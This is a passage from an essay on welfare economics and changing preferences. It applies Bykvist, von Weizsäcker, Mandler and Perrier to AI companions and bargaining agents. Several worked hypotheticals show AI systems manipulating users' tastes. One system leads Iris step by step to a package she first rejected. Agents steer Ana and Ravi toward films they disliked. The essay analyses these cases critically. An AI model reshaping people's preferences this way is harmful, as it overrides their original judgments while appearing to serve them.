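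The number of selves can vary too. Pettigrew assumes that the weights add up to 1, which he considers harmless when every possible history contains the same number of selves. When the numbers differ, he says the assumption may be implausible for the same reason as average utilitarianism, the view that we should judge populations by their average welfare. Under averaging, adding a contented self can make a life worse by lowering the average. If we use totals instead, every extra self with a positive score makes the life better. And if every new set of preferences counts as a separate self, a companion could add selves by changing Ana's tastes more often.

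These incentives also arise when the preferences belong to different people. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal by David Parkes and Ariel Procaccia for making group decisions over time while the members' preferences change. Under this proposal, the best policy may begin with actions that everyone dislikes, if these bring people's future preferences into agreement. Carroll and colleagues also looked briefly at several standard ways of combining people's welfare, including adding it up and giving priority to the worst off, but didn't find that these handled influence any better than the objectives they had already studied.

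### Selves that never come to exist

One response is to limit which self's opinions count. In *Prudence for Changing Selves*, Bykvist (2006) asks what someone should do for her own good when her decision will shape her preferences. He argues that a life should be judged by how she would feel about it while leading it, not by how she would feel about it if she led a different one.

Bykvist gives the reasons in more detail in *Well-being and Changing Preferences*. Suppose a woman can lead either of two lives, and whichever she leads, she will value the first at 0 and the second at 20. The second seems clearly better for her. Now add a third possible life in which she would value the first at 50 and the second at 5. If we add up the values from all three possible selves, the first life gets 50 and the second gets 45. But she won't lead the third life in either case, and Bykvist sees no reason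 to let the self who would have led it decide between the other two.

We can set out Ana's possible opinions in a similar grid.

| | Life with the choir | Life with the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Ana if the companion leaves her alone | 10 | 4 |
| Ana if the companion changes her | 3 | 9 |

If we add up each column, the two lives tie at 13. Bykvist would compare the 10 with the 9, since these are Ana's opinions of each life while she is leading it. The 3 belongs to a woman who will never exist if the companion leaves Ana alone, so it can't count against singing in the choir.

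Ana's case is different because she did love the choir before the companion changed her. Bykvist sets such changes aside. To keep his model simple, he assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life, which he says avoids the problem of conflicts over time. Ana's low opinion of the feed belongs to a self who existed, so his argument against counting merely possible selves gives us no reason to ignore it.

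Bykvist's view also has the drawback of rejecting the principle that one life is better for someone than another if she would prefer it whichever she led. Suppose she would value two lives at 0 and −2 if she led the first, and at 8 and 6 if she led the second. She would prefer the first life either way. But she would be indifferent to the first life while leading it and would like the second while leading it, so Bykvist concludes that the second isn't worse for her. This conclusion requires no common unit, only a neutral point that separates what she likes from what she dislikes.

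Bykvist has an independent argument against that principle, which also counts against one repair of the unanimity criterion. The repair gave a veto only to the selves who would exist under one of the two options being compared. Suppose there are three possible lives, A, B and C:

- If she leads A, she prefers C to A and A to B.
- If she leads B, she prefers A to B and B to C.
- If she leads C, she prefers B to C and C to A.

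The selves who would lead lives A and B both prefer A to B. Those who would lead B and C both prefer B to C, and those who would lead C and A both prefer C to A. If we compare each pair of lives by consulting only the two selves who would lead them, A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, even though each self's own preferences are consistent.

Ignoring selves who never exist still allows an AI system to create contented ones, and may even make this easier. In the case with scores of 0, −2, 8 and 6, a system that maximized how much the woman liked the life she was leading would choose the second life for her, although she would prefer the first whichever one she led. The tea drinker was in a similar position when a system served her coffee to raise her ratings.

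We could try to remove the incentive by counting a created self's dissatisfaction but not its satisfaction. Some philosophers similarly hold that a child's misery would be a reason not to have it, but its happiness wouldn't be a reason to have it. Derek's hatred of writing poetry would then count against the assistant that made him a poet, while Ana's love of the feed wouldn't count in the companion's favour. But the energised Diana's enjoyment of exercise wouldn't count in favour of the trainer that got her off the couch either. To credit the trainer for Diana's enjoyment but not the companion for Ana's, we need to distinguish between the two changes, and the weights on their selves don't do that.

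## Can outcomes be ranked by following the change step by step?

We can also follow a change step by step, rather than comparing only its start and end, as weighing Ana's selves does. People's tastes often change gradually as they get used to what they have. At each step, we can ask whether the latest move was an improvement by the tastes the person had at that time. If a series of improvements leads from one outcome to another and no such series leads back, we might conclude that the second outcome is better. This doesn't require a common scale, because each step uses only one ranking.

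### Habit formation

Economists speak of habit formation when past consumption shifts present tastes. Suppose Iris, an invented customer, spends 60 a month on AI-generated shows and live music. The shows are habit-forming. Each month she needs 80% of the hours she watched the month before, and any month that doesn't cover this need ranks below every month that does. She ranks the others by

(hours of shows − hours needed) × hours of live music.

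Iris does best by first buying the hours she needs and then splitting the rest of her money equally between the two goods. Live music costs 10 an hour. The shows cost 5 an hour at first and 2.50 after the price falls.

| Month | Hours of shows needed | Hours of shows bought | Hours of live music bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the price cut | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| First month after | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Second month after | 12.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 |
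| Third month after | 14.7 | 19.4 | 1.2 |
| Once she has settled | 16 | 20 | 1 |

In the end Iris spends five-sixths of her money on shows, as she did before the price cut. Someone with fixed tastes would buy the same amounts if she always ranked months by

(hours of shows)⁵ × hours of live music.

Economists call this a long-run utility function. The exponent is 5 because Iris's need is 80% of her past viewing, and 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

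Such a function doesn't always exist. *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (Pollak, 1976) studies people whose habits are linear, as Iris's are, and whose spending on each good rises in a straight line with income. Pollak showed that a single utility function can explain their settled purchases if and only if their short-run utility function is additive, meaning it can be written as a sum with a separate term for each good. Iris's function qualifies because its logarithm turns the product into a sum.

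Even when a long-run utility function exists, it may not measure welfare. Iris never ranks months by the fifth power of her viewing. If the company made its shows more habit-forming, so that she needed 90% of last month's hours, the exponent would rise from 5 to 10. The function would then give the shows much more weight, although Iris had only found them harder to give up. The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker has offered the further argument we need to use the function as a standard of welfare.

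### Improvement paths

Von Weizsäcker published a first version in 1971 for a world with two goods. Pollak's article included a counterexample to one of von Weizsäcker's conjectures about long-run utility functions. According to von Weizsäcker's 2005 paper, *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, many theorists believed his results couldn't extend beyond two goods, and nobody followed them up. The paper extends them to any number of goods.

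In his model, tastes follow consumption according to the law

dq/dt = Qx − αq.

Here x is a bundle, which lists how much of each good the person consumes, and q is a list of numbers describing her tastes. Q determines how each good affects those tastes, and α determines how quickly the effects of past consumption fade. If she keeps consuming the same bundle, q settles at Qx/α, and her tastes are then adapted to that bundle. The law leaves out other influences, such as her age.

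A person's utility is U(x; q), where x is her consumption and q is her tastes. Von Weizsäcker gives no meaning to comparisons of utility between different values of q, so when her consumption and tastes change together, he counts only the part of the change in U that comes from consumption. This avoids the mistake that Broome found in Yaari's model of addiction.

A moment t is an improvement point if the consumer's bundle at t is at least as good as her bundles just before t, judged by her tastes at t. Bundles after t are not part of the comparison. If her budget stays constant while her tastes drift, she always buys whatever suits her current tastes best, so by those tastes both her past and future purchases look worse. Requiring later bundles to look better as well would rule out these ordinary adjustments.

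An improvement path consists of improvement points and ends with a definite gain. Von Weizsäcker's Improvement Axiom is that someone whose tastes are adapted to her current bundle prefers an improvement path starting from that bundle to keeping the bundle unchanged, even if she knows her tastes will change along the way. He considers this highly plausible, and it is his only assumption about how people compare lives with different tastes.

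His main theorem has five conditions:

- **Unique demand:** for any tastes and prices, one affordable bundle is best, and the set of bundles she might choose at some price doesn't depend on her tastes.
- **Non-saturation:** more of every good is always better.
- **Long-run demand:** if prices and income stay constant, she settles on the same bundle whatever tastes she started with.
- **Continuity:** very small changes in bundles or tastes never reverse a strict preference.
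- **Non-circularity:** no improvement path that begins with adapted tastes returns to its starting bundle.

Under these five conditions, there is a function V that ranks every pair of bundles. V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement path leads from x to y, starting with tastes adapted to x. V also explains the person's settled purchases, so it is a long-run utility function as well as a ranking by improvement paths. At least one of the five conditions therefore fails wherever Pollak showed that no long-run utility function exists.

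The proof starts with a person who, after prices change, gradually settles on a new bundle although she could still afford the old one. Each purchase along the way is the best available by her tastes at the time, so the purchases form an improvement path once the proof adds a small gain at the end. If her settled choices formed a cycle, we could join these paths into a loop, which the fifth condition rules out. By a standard result in economics, a single ranking can explain choices that never cycle in this way.

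Iris doesn't quite meet the first condition, because the bundles she might choose depend on her habit, but we can check her case directly. Suppose she is offered r times as many hours of shows as last month and s times as many hours of live music. By her current tastes this is an improvement if

(5r − 4) · s > 1.

Since r⁵ is never less than 5r − 4, r⁵ · s is also greater than 1. Every improvement therefore raises the value of her long-run utility function, so no series of improvements can bring her back to where she began.

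### Why adaptive tastes resist circles

The 2005 paper assumes non-circularity and treats it as the definition of adaptive preferences. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) gives a separate definition that compares two bundles at a time. Preferences are adaptive if anyone who prefers y to x while used to x would still prefer y once used to y. In von Weizsäcker's example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences also meet this definition, as a special case.

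People with adaptive preferences resist change. A new bundle has to be good enough to overcome their attachment to the old one, and once they have switched, they become attached to the new one. This makes it hard to lead them back to the old bundle through further improvements.

It is much easier with someone who comes to prefer whatever he has less of. Suppose Felix values each hour of the entertainment he had less of last month at 2 and each hour of the other at 1. He starts with 9 hours of shows and 3 of live music.

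| Felix has (shows, music) | Company offers | Value of what he has | Value of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 3 | 3, 8 | 15 | 19 |
| 3, 8 | 8, 3 | 14 | 19 |

Felix accepts both offers and ends up with one fewer hour of shows than he started with, which is worse by any of his tastes. The company can then start another round. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences anti-adaptive.

Someone who wants fish after several days of meat, and then meat again, may have a stable taste for a varied diet, and so may not be as easy to exploit as Felix. Von Weizsäcker handles these cases by making each period long enough to cover the whole cycle, such as a month of meals instead of a single day.

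Adaptive preferences alone don't rule out circles, as he shows with three bundles:

- Used to A, she prefers B to A and A to C.
- Used to B, she prefers C to B and B to A.
- Used to C, she prefers A to C and C to B.

Each time she switches to a bundle she prefers, she still prefers it to the one she left once she is used to it. Yet she would go from A to B to C and back to A. Her rankings are the same as those in Bykvist's three lives if we swap the labels B and C.

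To exclude such cases in a month-by-month version of the model, von Weizsäcker adds conditions on how preferences fit together. With two goods, it is enough that preferences are continuous, that more is better, and that an indifference curve (a line joining bundles the person likes equally) crosses the curve for any different tastes only once. With more goods, he also assumes, roughly, that if someone can improve from x to z by way of y, she can also get there by way of some mixture of x and z. *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability* summarizes von Weizsäcker (2014) as showing that improvements never form a circle if and only if preferences are adaptive.

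He also gives a shorter proof for readers willing to assume that happiness is measurable. Suppose people are happiest with a bundle once they are used to it. Each improvement then makes them happier, and getting used to the new bundle can only make them happier still. Their happiness therefore rises along the whole path, so they can't return to their starting point.

### Small steps to an outcome Iris rejected

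Suppose Iris gets her entertainment in monthly packages. She starts with 6 hours of shows and 12 hours of live music, which is what she is used to. An AI system whose goal is to get her to watch more shows chooses which packages to offer.

| Iris has (shows, music) | System offers | What she has, by current tastes | The offer, by current tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 12 | 18, 1 | 14.4 | 13.2 |
| 6, 12 | 10, 3 | 14.4 | 15.6 |
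| 10, 3 | 18, 1 | 6 | 10 |

Iris would turn down 18 hours of shows and 1 of live music if the system offered them right away. But she accepts 10 and 3, gets used to watching more, and then accepts 18 and 1. The last package is the best of the three by her long-run utility function. A month with 6 hours of shows would need more than 243 hours of live music to beat it.

Both steps also pass the unanimity criterion, since Iris approves each one before and after her tastes adjust to it, but the whole change fails because she rejected the last package by her original tastes. She uses those tastes to judge only the first step, and judges each later step by tastes that the previous steps have changed. A system can therefore bypass her original objections by dividing a change into smaller steps. Under von Weizsäcker's conditions, this always works if the outcome ranks higher under V.

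A defender can reply that Iris wanted each change when she made it, and that nobody deceived her. This matters for whether the system treated her acceptably. But the Improvement Axiom also implies that at the start she would prefer the whole path to staying as she was. If she saw the last package then, she might well prefer to stay as she was. Von Weizsäcker stresses that people may be unable to predict their own tastes five or ten years ahead. A system with data on many similar users, however, may predict Iris's quite well.

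Christoph Vanberg, an economist at Heidelberg, doubts the axiom for similar reasons. In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, he finds it plausible for someone learning to enjoy the piano but much less so for someone developing a habit of drinking or smoking, even though tastes may adapt to consumption in both cases. An AI trainer might likewise start Diana, tired on her couch, with a five-minute walk and work up to exercise she would have refused at first. Her path could have the same form as Iris's, although many people would welcome only Diana's. Wolfgang Spohn reaches a related conclusion about economic models of people who foresee changes in their preferences. *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* describes two decision problems and gives two interpretations of each. Different strategies seem reasonable under the two interpretations,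 although the model is the same.

Vanberg also points out that the axiom concerns whole paths, while V ranks single bundles. To get from one to the other, we have to assume that the end of a preferred path is better than its beginning, even if the person disagrees at the beginning. Someone who accepts that assumption could use V to justify giving Iris the last package straight away, against her wishes, as a parent might make a child practise the piano. Vanberg finds this hard to reconcile with von Weizsäcker's emphasis on individual liberty. He adds that we don't need a single correct ranking if we care mainly about letting people choose.

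Iris's numbers give another reason for doubt. Suppose they measure satisfaction on a common scale. She then gets 14.4 from her original package but only 3.6 from the last one after she is used to it, because her need has risen to 14.4 hours. She is like a smoker who needs more cigarettes to get less pleasure. Her preferences are adaptive and her improvements never lead in a circle, but the shorter proof also assumes that she is happiest with a bundle once she is used to it, and here she isn't. We can't tell from her choices alone whether the numbers measure satisfaction, so her choices can't rule out that she ends up less satisfied.

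If Elster's fox with the sour grapes used to eat grapes and then lost them, the loss wasn't an improvement by his tastes at the time, and getting used to it doesn't make it one. Following the steps works better here than asking him afterwards. But if he never had any grapes, deprivation had already shaped his tastes before the first step, and he may accept a poor offer as an improvement. Elster also distinguishes between deliberate and unnoticed changes of taste, but the law does not.

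### Von Weizsäcker's later work on persuasion

In the models so far, people's tastes change because of their own consumption. In *Freedom and Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2024) brings these results together and extends the theory to how people influence each other. He argues that the experimental findings that contradict fixed preferences are consistent with adaptive ones. For tastes that change continuously, he shows that a series of improvements can't lead back to its starting point if preferences are "smoothly adaptive". He explains in his 2013 draft that this means a suitably constructed utility index for a constant bundle never falls while someone gets used to that bundle.

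The book also treats imitating other people as a kind of adaptive preference. Von Weizsäcker concludes that a free society, in which citizens' rights have to be compatible in practice, can allow advertising in most cases. This conclusion is about what governments should permit, so it can be right even if a particular advertisement leaves its audience worse off. In *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy* (2017), he had already treated influence on other people's preferences as needing to be legitimised, and argued that a market economy needs a deliberative democracy to be legitimate.

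In his 2013 draft, von Weizsäcker praises "preference entrepreneurs", who introduce products that most people would have rejected beforehand but approve of once they have them. He counts this as an advantage of markets, because people with adaptive preferences tend to favour what they are used to, so a majority of them would tend to vote for leaving things as they are. A company could describe its AI companion in the same way. But because of the same tendency, we should expect some approval from users even when the product is no better. Their approval is weaker evidence than an improvement path, because they never had to approve the first step.

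### When an AI system chooses how tastes change

The theorem doesn't cover Ana's case, because her companion changed her tastes by talking to her, and in the model tastes change only through consumption. Her case also conflicts with the third condition, because she has no single settled choice. With the same four evenings available, she would keep choosing the choir if she started with her earlier preferences and the feed if she started with her later ones. Von Weizsäcker recognises that where people end up may depend on where they start, and says this raises many questions about welfare.

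Even when the theorem applies, it takes the law of taste change as given. The company that supplies Iris's shows can influence that law by making the shows more or less habit-forming. If they weren't habit-forming at all, she would rank months by hours of shows times hours of live music, and her original package would beat the last one by 72 to 18. Once her need exceeds about 56% of her past viewing, the long-run ranking of these two packages reverses. We would then be judging the company by a standard it set when it designed the product.

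An AI system could also change the law partway through. Suppose Iris has reached 18 hours of shows and 1 of live music. The system breaks her viewing habit and makes live music habit-forming, so that she needs 80% of last month's hours of music. By her new tastes, her current hours are worth 18 × (1 − 0.8) = 3.6. The system offers her 6 hours of shows and 1.5 of live music, worth 6 × (1.5 − 0.8) = 4.2, and she accepts. She began with 6 hours of shows and 12 of live music, so she has lost seven-eighths of her live music and gained nothing, even though every step was an improvement by her tastes at the time. Under either law alone, her improvements could never have formed a circle.

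Forbidding the system to change the law would prevent this loss, but it wouldn't affect the first two steps, which happened under a single law. Before those steps, the company could show Iris the whole series of packages, explain how her tastes are likely to change, and ask whether she wants to begin. This would test the Improvement Axiom instead of assuming it. Iris might refuse, even though someone starting the piano might well agree to years of gradual change on these terms. If we accept her refusal, we are relying on her earlier preferences about the whole path and no longer treating her approval of each step as decisive.

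## Why can the Pareto criterion become ill-defined for a whole economy?

Iris approved each new package by the tastes she had at the time, yet she ended up with one she had rejected at the start. If the tastes of a whole population change in this way, the Pareto criterion runs into trouble. Whether a move is a Pareto improvement depends on the preference profile, which is a list of everyone's rankings. Economists normally take one profile as given and compare outcomes by it. If each outcome produces its own profile, "Y is a Pareto improvement on X" could mean any of the following:

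- Y is an improvement by the preferences people have in X.
- Y is an improvement by the preferences people have in Y.
- Y is an improvement by both sets of preferences.
- Y satisfies the preferences people have in Y better than X satisfies the preferences they have in X.

The last reading requires a common scale for satisfaction before and after the change. The others require only rankings but can lead to opposite conclusions.

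### Two people and two outcomes

Suppose Ana and her neighbour Ravi can either both spend their evenings singing in the choir (outcome X) or both spend them watching the AI-generated feed (outcome Y). Their tastes depend on which outcome they live in.

In an "attached" society, people come to prefer whatever they have, so Ana and Ravi both prefer X while living in X and Y while living in Y. In a "restless" society, people come to prefer whatever they lack, so both prefer Y while living in X and X while living in Y.

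| Preferences used to judge a move | Attached society | Restless society |
|---|---|---|
| Those people have before it | Neither move is an improvement | Both moves are improvements |
| Those people have after it | Both moves are improvements | Neither move is an improvement |
| Both | Neither move is an improvement | Neither move is an improvement |

In the attached society, each outcome is Pareto-superior to the other when judged by the preferences it produces. In the restless society, Ana and Ravi unanimously approve moving from X to Y, and then approve moving back. If each move takes a day of their free time, they return to X having lost two days, though both approved each move. Albert and Hahnel's *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* quotes a similar childhood fantasy about someone who can walk anywhere without going uphill because the landscape changes along the way. She could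 walk downhill all day and finish where she started. Von Weizsäcker's conditions exclude such cycles for one person whose tastes follow her consumption, but not for people whose tastes an AI system changes by talking to them.

If living in Y makes everyone prefer Y, approval from a million people is little better evidence that the change is good than Ana's approval alone. Unanimous approval normally seems like strong evidence because people with different interests have all accepted the change, but here the change itself makes them agree.

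The contradiction and the circle depend on everyone changing their mind. If Ravi preferred Y wherever he lived, X could never be Pareto-superior to Y, and a large economy will usually contain someone like him. But changing even one person's preferences can change the verdict on a plan. Suppose 999 people want to turn the choir's hall into a cinema for AI-generated films, and only Ana objects. Under the Pareto criterion, the plan doesn't count as an improvement unless they compensate her enough to win her agreement. If an AI system persuades her to love the films instead, the same plan becomes a Pareto improvement when judged by the new preferences. The criterion protects individuals by letting any one of them block a verdict of improvement, but that protection is weaker when changing someone's mind costs less than compensating her.

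### Missing preferences, contradictions and silence

The criterion can fail here in three ways, and each needs a different remedy. If nobody has specified a profile, the question of whether Y is a Pareto improvement on X is incomplete. We can complete it by choosing one, but then we have to defend the choice.

A rule such as "use the preferences people will have afterwards" leads to contradictions because it selects different profiles for different moves. Each comparison is well defined, but in the attached society the comparisons together imply that X is better than Y and Y is better than X. To avoid this, we have to use the same preferences to judge the move from X to Y and the move back.

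If we require both profiles to agree, X and Y go unranked in both the attached society and the restless one. This rule is consistent as long as we use the same profiles in every comparison. If we use only the profiles of people who would exist under the two outcomes being compared, Bykvist's cycle of three lives can return. An economy has a vast number of possible outcomes, so gaps in the ranking may matter more than they seem to when there are only two.

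### How much goes unranked

*Indecisiveness in behavioral welfare economics* (Mandler 2008) applies a unanimity rule like Bernheim and Rangel's to the selves of everyone in a society. Suppose Ana and Ravi each have some hours of the feed and of live music, which they can trade. The table shows how many hours of music each self considers equal in value to one hour of the feed.

| | Earlier self | Later self |
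|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.5 | 2 |
| Ravi | 0.4 | 1.5 |

If we counted only the earlier selves, Ana and Ravi could both gain from a small trade. Ravi could give Ana an hour of the feed for 0.45 hours of music, which is more than that hour is worth to him and less than it is worth to her.

If we count both of each person's selves, Ana would give at most 0.5 hours of music for an hour of Ravi's feed time, but he would want at least 1.5. If Ravi wanted an hour of Ana's feed time instead, he would give at most 0.4 hours of music, but she would want at least 2. No small trade is acceptable to every self, and if their preferences have the usual shape, no large one is either. Their starting allocation therefore counts as Pareto efficient. So does any allocation close to it, because a small change in what they own changes these numbers only slightly.

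With two people and two goods, the possible allocations form a rectangle. Here the efficient ones fill an area of it, whereas in the usual theory they form a curve. With I people and L goods, the set of possible allocations has L(I − 1) dimensions and the usual efficient set has I − 1. Mandler proves that, for almost all economies meeting his conditions, the efficient set has the full L(I − 1) dimensions. Almost every efficient allocation is then surrounded by others that are also efficient. Mandler adds in the 2014 version that a small amount of disagreement between selves can make every allocation efficient.

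The full result requires the selves to disagree about the relative value of all the goods, which generally takes at least as many selves as goods. If they disagree about fewer goods, the efficient set grows by less. With 1,000 people and 20 goods, the set of possible allocations has 19,980 dimensions and the usual efficient set has 999. If everyone's selves disagree about just one good, the efficient set has 1,998 dimensions by Mandler's formula.

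He concludes that policymakers would have no reason to correct a small distortion. Suppose a badly designed tax leads Ana to trade as if an hour of the feed were worth 1.1 hours of music, and Ravi as if it were worth 0.9. Economists would normally call this inefficient, since both could gain by trading at a rate in between. But each person's selves disagree over a range that includes both numbers, so nobody can identify a trade that all four selves would accept.

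The more an AI system changes people's tastes, the more each person's selves disagree, and the fewer trades count as improvements. AI companies therefore have an incentive to give their customers conflicting preferences, because this could make their markets look efficient. ParetoUD had a similar defect, since it permitted a system to do less when the system had more ways of changing people.

Mandler notes that the problem would disappear if we could compare utility across selves, because we could then combine each person's selves into one complete ranking. In separate work, Mandler finds that utilitarian methods, which add up people's welfare, leave far fewer optimal allocations, sometimes only one, and can do so even when individuals' rankings are incomplete. But these methods weigh one person's gain against another's loss, which economists adopted the Pareto criterion to avoid.

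### What survives of the first welfare theorem

According to the first welfare theorem, competitive markets are Pareto efficient under certain conditions. To prove it, suppose some other feasible allocation would make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Anyone who would be better off can't afford her new bundle at market prices, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, assuming people can always improve a bundle by spending a little more. The new bundles would therefore cost more in total than the old ones. But under competition, no feasible allocation is worth more at market prices than the one the market produced, so the alternative can't exist.

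The proof judges the alternative by the preferences people had when they bought their bundles. Suppose Ana and Ravi each start with 6 hours of the feed and 6 hours of live music. Whatever the prices, Ana spends a quarter of her budget on the feed and Ravi spends three-quarters of his. They trade the feed for music hour for hour. Then their AI companions swap their tastes, and they trade again from the same starting point.

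| | Ana's feed and music | Ravi's feed and music |
|---|---|---|
| Trading with earlier tastes | 3 and 9 | 9 and 3 |
| Trading with later tastes | 9 and 3 | 3 and 9 |

Each outcome is efficient by the tastes people had when they traded. But by their earlier tastes, the second outcome is wasteful, because Ana and Ravi could swap bundles and both be better off. By their later tastes, the first outcome is wasteful for the same reason. Two competitive markets have reproduced the attached society. The theorem holds in each, but it can't be used to judge whether the companions should have reversed the tastes.

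Cowen (1993), in *The Scope and Limits of Preference Sovereignty*, uses "preference sovereignty" for the norm of judging policies by how well they satisfy people's tastes. He notes that economists define gains from trade relative to fixed rankings. Once Ana and Ravi have traded on their earlier tastes, no gains from trade remain. If their companions then reverse those tastes, each wants the other's bundle, and new gains appear although nobody has produced anything. A marketplace that earned a commission on every trade could keep reversing their tastes and collect a commission each time. Each trade would use up the gains available at the time, so we can't use the total gains from trade to measure how much good the marketplace has done.

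We can still rely on the Pareto criterion when a policy hardly affects what people want. For example, a government can probably treat tastes as fixed when it compares two ways to tax bread. It can't do so when deciding whether to license AI companions, because changing people's tastes may be a large part of what the companions do.

### People who foresee their own changes

The economist Herbert Gintis argued that the welfare theorems fail once the economy shapes preferences, and Pollak disagreed. Albert and Hahnel side with Pollak but argue that changing preferences matter for another reason.

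In Albert and Hahnel's model, each person chooses a lifetime plan for what she will consume and what work she will do in every period. The plan determines her personal characteristics in each period, which determine how much she enjoys what she does. A welfare function combines her enjoyment in all periods into one number, so we can define a well-being function, WB, that assigns a number to each plan. Her preferences change during her life, but her ranking of whole plans stays fixed. The proof of the first welfare theorem therefore works as before, with WB in place of an ordinary utility function. Albert and Hahnel conclude that any competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient by people's WB functions if people foresee how their choices will change them and the other usual assumptions hold.

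Gintis argued that changing preferences make multiple equilibria more likely, and that a planning board would have to select an efficient one. Albert and Hahnel reply that all the equilibria are efficient under their assumptions, so the board is unnecessary. But the theorem doesn't rank the equilibria, even if people have quite different tastes in each.

The theorem also applies only if an equilibrium exists, and changing tastes make this less certain. Albert and Hahnel give the example of music lessons, which might bring increasing returns because they help someone appreciate concerts for the rest of her life. A small change in price could then make her jump from few lessons to many, so there may be no prices at which supply equals demand.

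The WB function is a fixed standard, but it combines Ana's enjoyment of the choir when she loves singing with her enjoyment of the feed when she loves watching it. This requires a common scale, which her rankings don't provide. Albert and Hahnel assume this problem doesn't arise, just as the standard model assumes that tastes don't change.

They also exclude externalities, which are effects on other people that no price reflects. In the model, people's own choices change their characteristics. Ana's use of an AI companion could be one of those choices, but only if she knew how it would change her and considered this when deciding whether to pay for it. If the companion changes her in ways she didn't foresee, or changes Ravi because his friends use it, the theorem doesn't apply.

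Albert and Hahnel call the economy in this theorem a "marshmallow economy" because it adjusts entirely to what people want, including what they want to want. They consider the result almost trivial. It applies to any economy free of distortions, and they think real markets have distortions.

### How distorted prices change tastes

According to Albert and Hahnel, changing preferences matter most when prices are wrong. They prove that if an economy overcharges for an activity, people buy less of it and also develop less of a taste for it. The shortfall is therefore larger than an economist who treats tastes as fixed would predict, and it grows over time.

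In a choir, for example, each singer's presence benefits the others. Suppose a rehearsal costs 3 per singer, and each singer's attendance is worth 1 to the rest of the choir. The net cost to society is then 2 per singer, but the market price is 3. Nadia can take singing lessons before she decides how often to attend. If she takes y lessons and goes to c rehearsals, the last rehearsal is worth 4 + y − c to her. The lessons cost y² in total.

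| Price of a rehearsal | Lessons | Rehearsals |
|---|---|---|
| 2, the true net cost | 2 | 4 |
| 3, if her lessons stay the same | 2 | 3 |
| 3, if she adjusts her lessons too | 1 | 2 |

The higher price leads Nadia to miss two rehearsals, partly because it also makes lessons less worthwhile. She takes fewer lessons and so enjoys singing less. An economist who treated her taste as fixed would expect her to miss only one rehearsal.

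The full loss is also hard to detect afterwards. If we take Nadia's new taste as given, correcting the price would bring her back to only three rehearsals, and society would seem to be losing 0.5. Its real loss is 1, because she would also have taken another lesson at the correct price. Albert and Hahnel call this "disguised distortion". They add that people who adjust unconsciously, or forget that they adjusted, may think they are simply getting what they want.

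They argue that markets generally overcharge for activities with unusually large benefits to others, and that people respond by learning to need those activities less. AI entertainment that people watch alone could strengthen this tendency by giving them a cheap alternative to choirs, even if nobody manipulates them. But we can conclude that Nadia has lost something only if she has a fixed ranking of her whole life, including the lessons. Without one, we would have to choose whether to judge her by her taste with two lessons or her taste with one.

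### AI agents that bargain for their users

Suppose Ana and Ravi want to spend Friday evenings together, and each has an AI agent that negotiates for them.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Concert | Play | AI-generated films |
| Ravi | Play | Concert | AI-generated films |

The agents are honest, and each always tries to get what its user currently wants. Ana and Ravi both start out preferring either the concert or the play to the films, so by those preferences the agents should agree on one of those two. But the agents also talk to Ana and Ravi every day, and people tend to grow fonder of what their agents praise. The films are easy to arrange, so the agents praise them. After a few weeks, Ana and Ravi both rank the films first and happily agree to watch them.

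This outcome is the best for both users by their final preferences and the worst for both by the preferences they started with. If the agents had instead taught both users to love concerts, the users would also have agreed unanimously. Requiring both users' consent therefore affects how much persuading the agents must do first, but doesn't limit what the agents can agree on.

Faithful service isn't enough to meet the conditions of Perrier's version of the first welfare theorem. Two of its seven conditions apply here. One requires an agent to pursue its user's welfare, or the market to correct for any difference between the agent's objective and that welfare. Another forbids manipulating people's autonomy, beliefs or preference formation unless prices compensate for the effect or institutions govern it. Ana's agent may fully meet the condition on faithful service and still violate the one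 on manipulation.

Perrier also derives a limit on how much welfare a user can lose by delegating a choice. If D is the difference between the agent's objective and the user's welfare, measured on a common scale, the loss is at most twice the largest absolute value of D. For a perfectly faithful agent, D is always zero and so is the limit. But the calculation takes the user's welfare function as given. If the agent first changes what Ana wants and then serves her new preferences faithfully, D is zero when measured with her new welfare function, so the calculation shows no loss.

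### What the new welfare theorems prove

Perrier's first theorem extends the classical one by treating rights over one's own choices as goods alongside ordinary ones. It shows that the usual proof still works if prices or institutions cover everything relevant to welfare. Each person's welfare is W(x, r, s), where x is what she consumes, r is her autonomy-related rights, and s is the state of society's institutions, including its rules on manipulation. The theorem compares only outcomes with the same s, and Perrier acknowledges that an outcome that is efficient under one set of institutions may be worse than an outcome under another. The theorem therefore can't establish whether a society that permits taste-changing companions is better than one that forbids them.

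Perrier shows that if somebody manipulates preferences and no price or rule covers it, the proof no longer guarantees efficiency, though the outcome may still be efficient. Perrier suggests restoring the guarantee with a corrective price, such as a tax equal to the harm the manipulation does. This is the standard remedy for pollution, where it works because smoke doesn't change how its victims value clean air. In Ana's case, we would first have to decide which of her preferences to use to measure the harm. The move from the choir to the feed harms her by her earlier preferences, so the companion should pay a tax, but it benefits her by her later ones, so the companion should receive a subsidy.

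Under the second welfare theorem, if preferences and technology have a suitable shape, a government can reach any efficient outcome by redistributing wealth and then letting people trade in markets. In a separate paper, Perrier lists conditions that the standard proof needs in an economy with superintelligent AI. One concerns timing. The government announces prices and transfers, people receive their money, and then they trade. If an AI system changes someone's tastes between the transfer and the trade, she may no longer choose the bundle the government planned for her.

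Suppose the government gives Ana enough money to buy 3 hours of the feed and 9 of music at equal prices. If a companion reverses her taste before she shops, she will buy 9 hours of the feed and 3 of music instead. The government could try to anticipate this, but it would then have to decide whether to aim for the outcome that suits her old taste or her new one. Perrier's proof is correct but shows little more than this example does, because it assumes that she now prefers something else she can afford. It also doesn't settle whether the government could reach the planned outcome by other means.

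The same paper proposes that superintelligent systems may have "economic preference superposition", meaning several sets of preferences, with the active set depending on context. Perrier presents this as a hypothesis, based partly on an analogy with how neural networks store many features in overlapping form. Neither paper measures preferences in an actual market, so we can't use them to estimate how often AI systems make markets inefficient.

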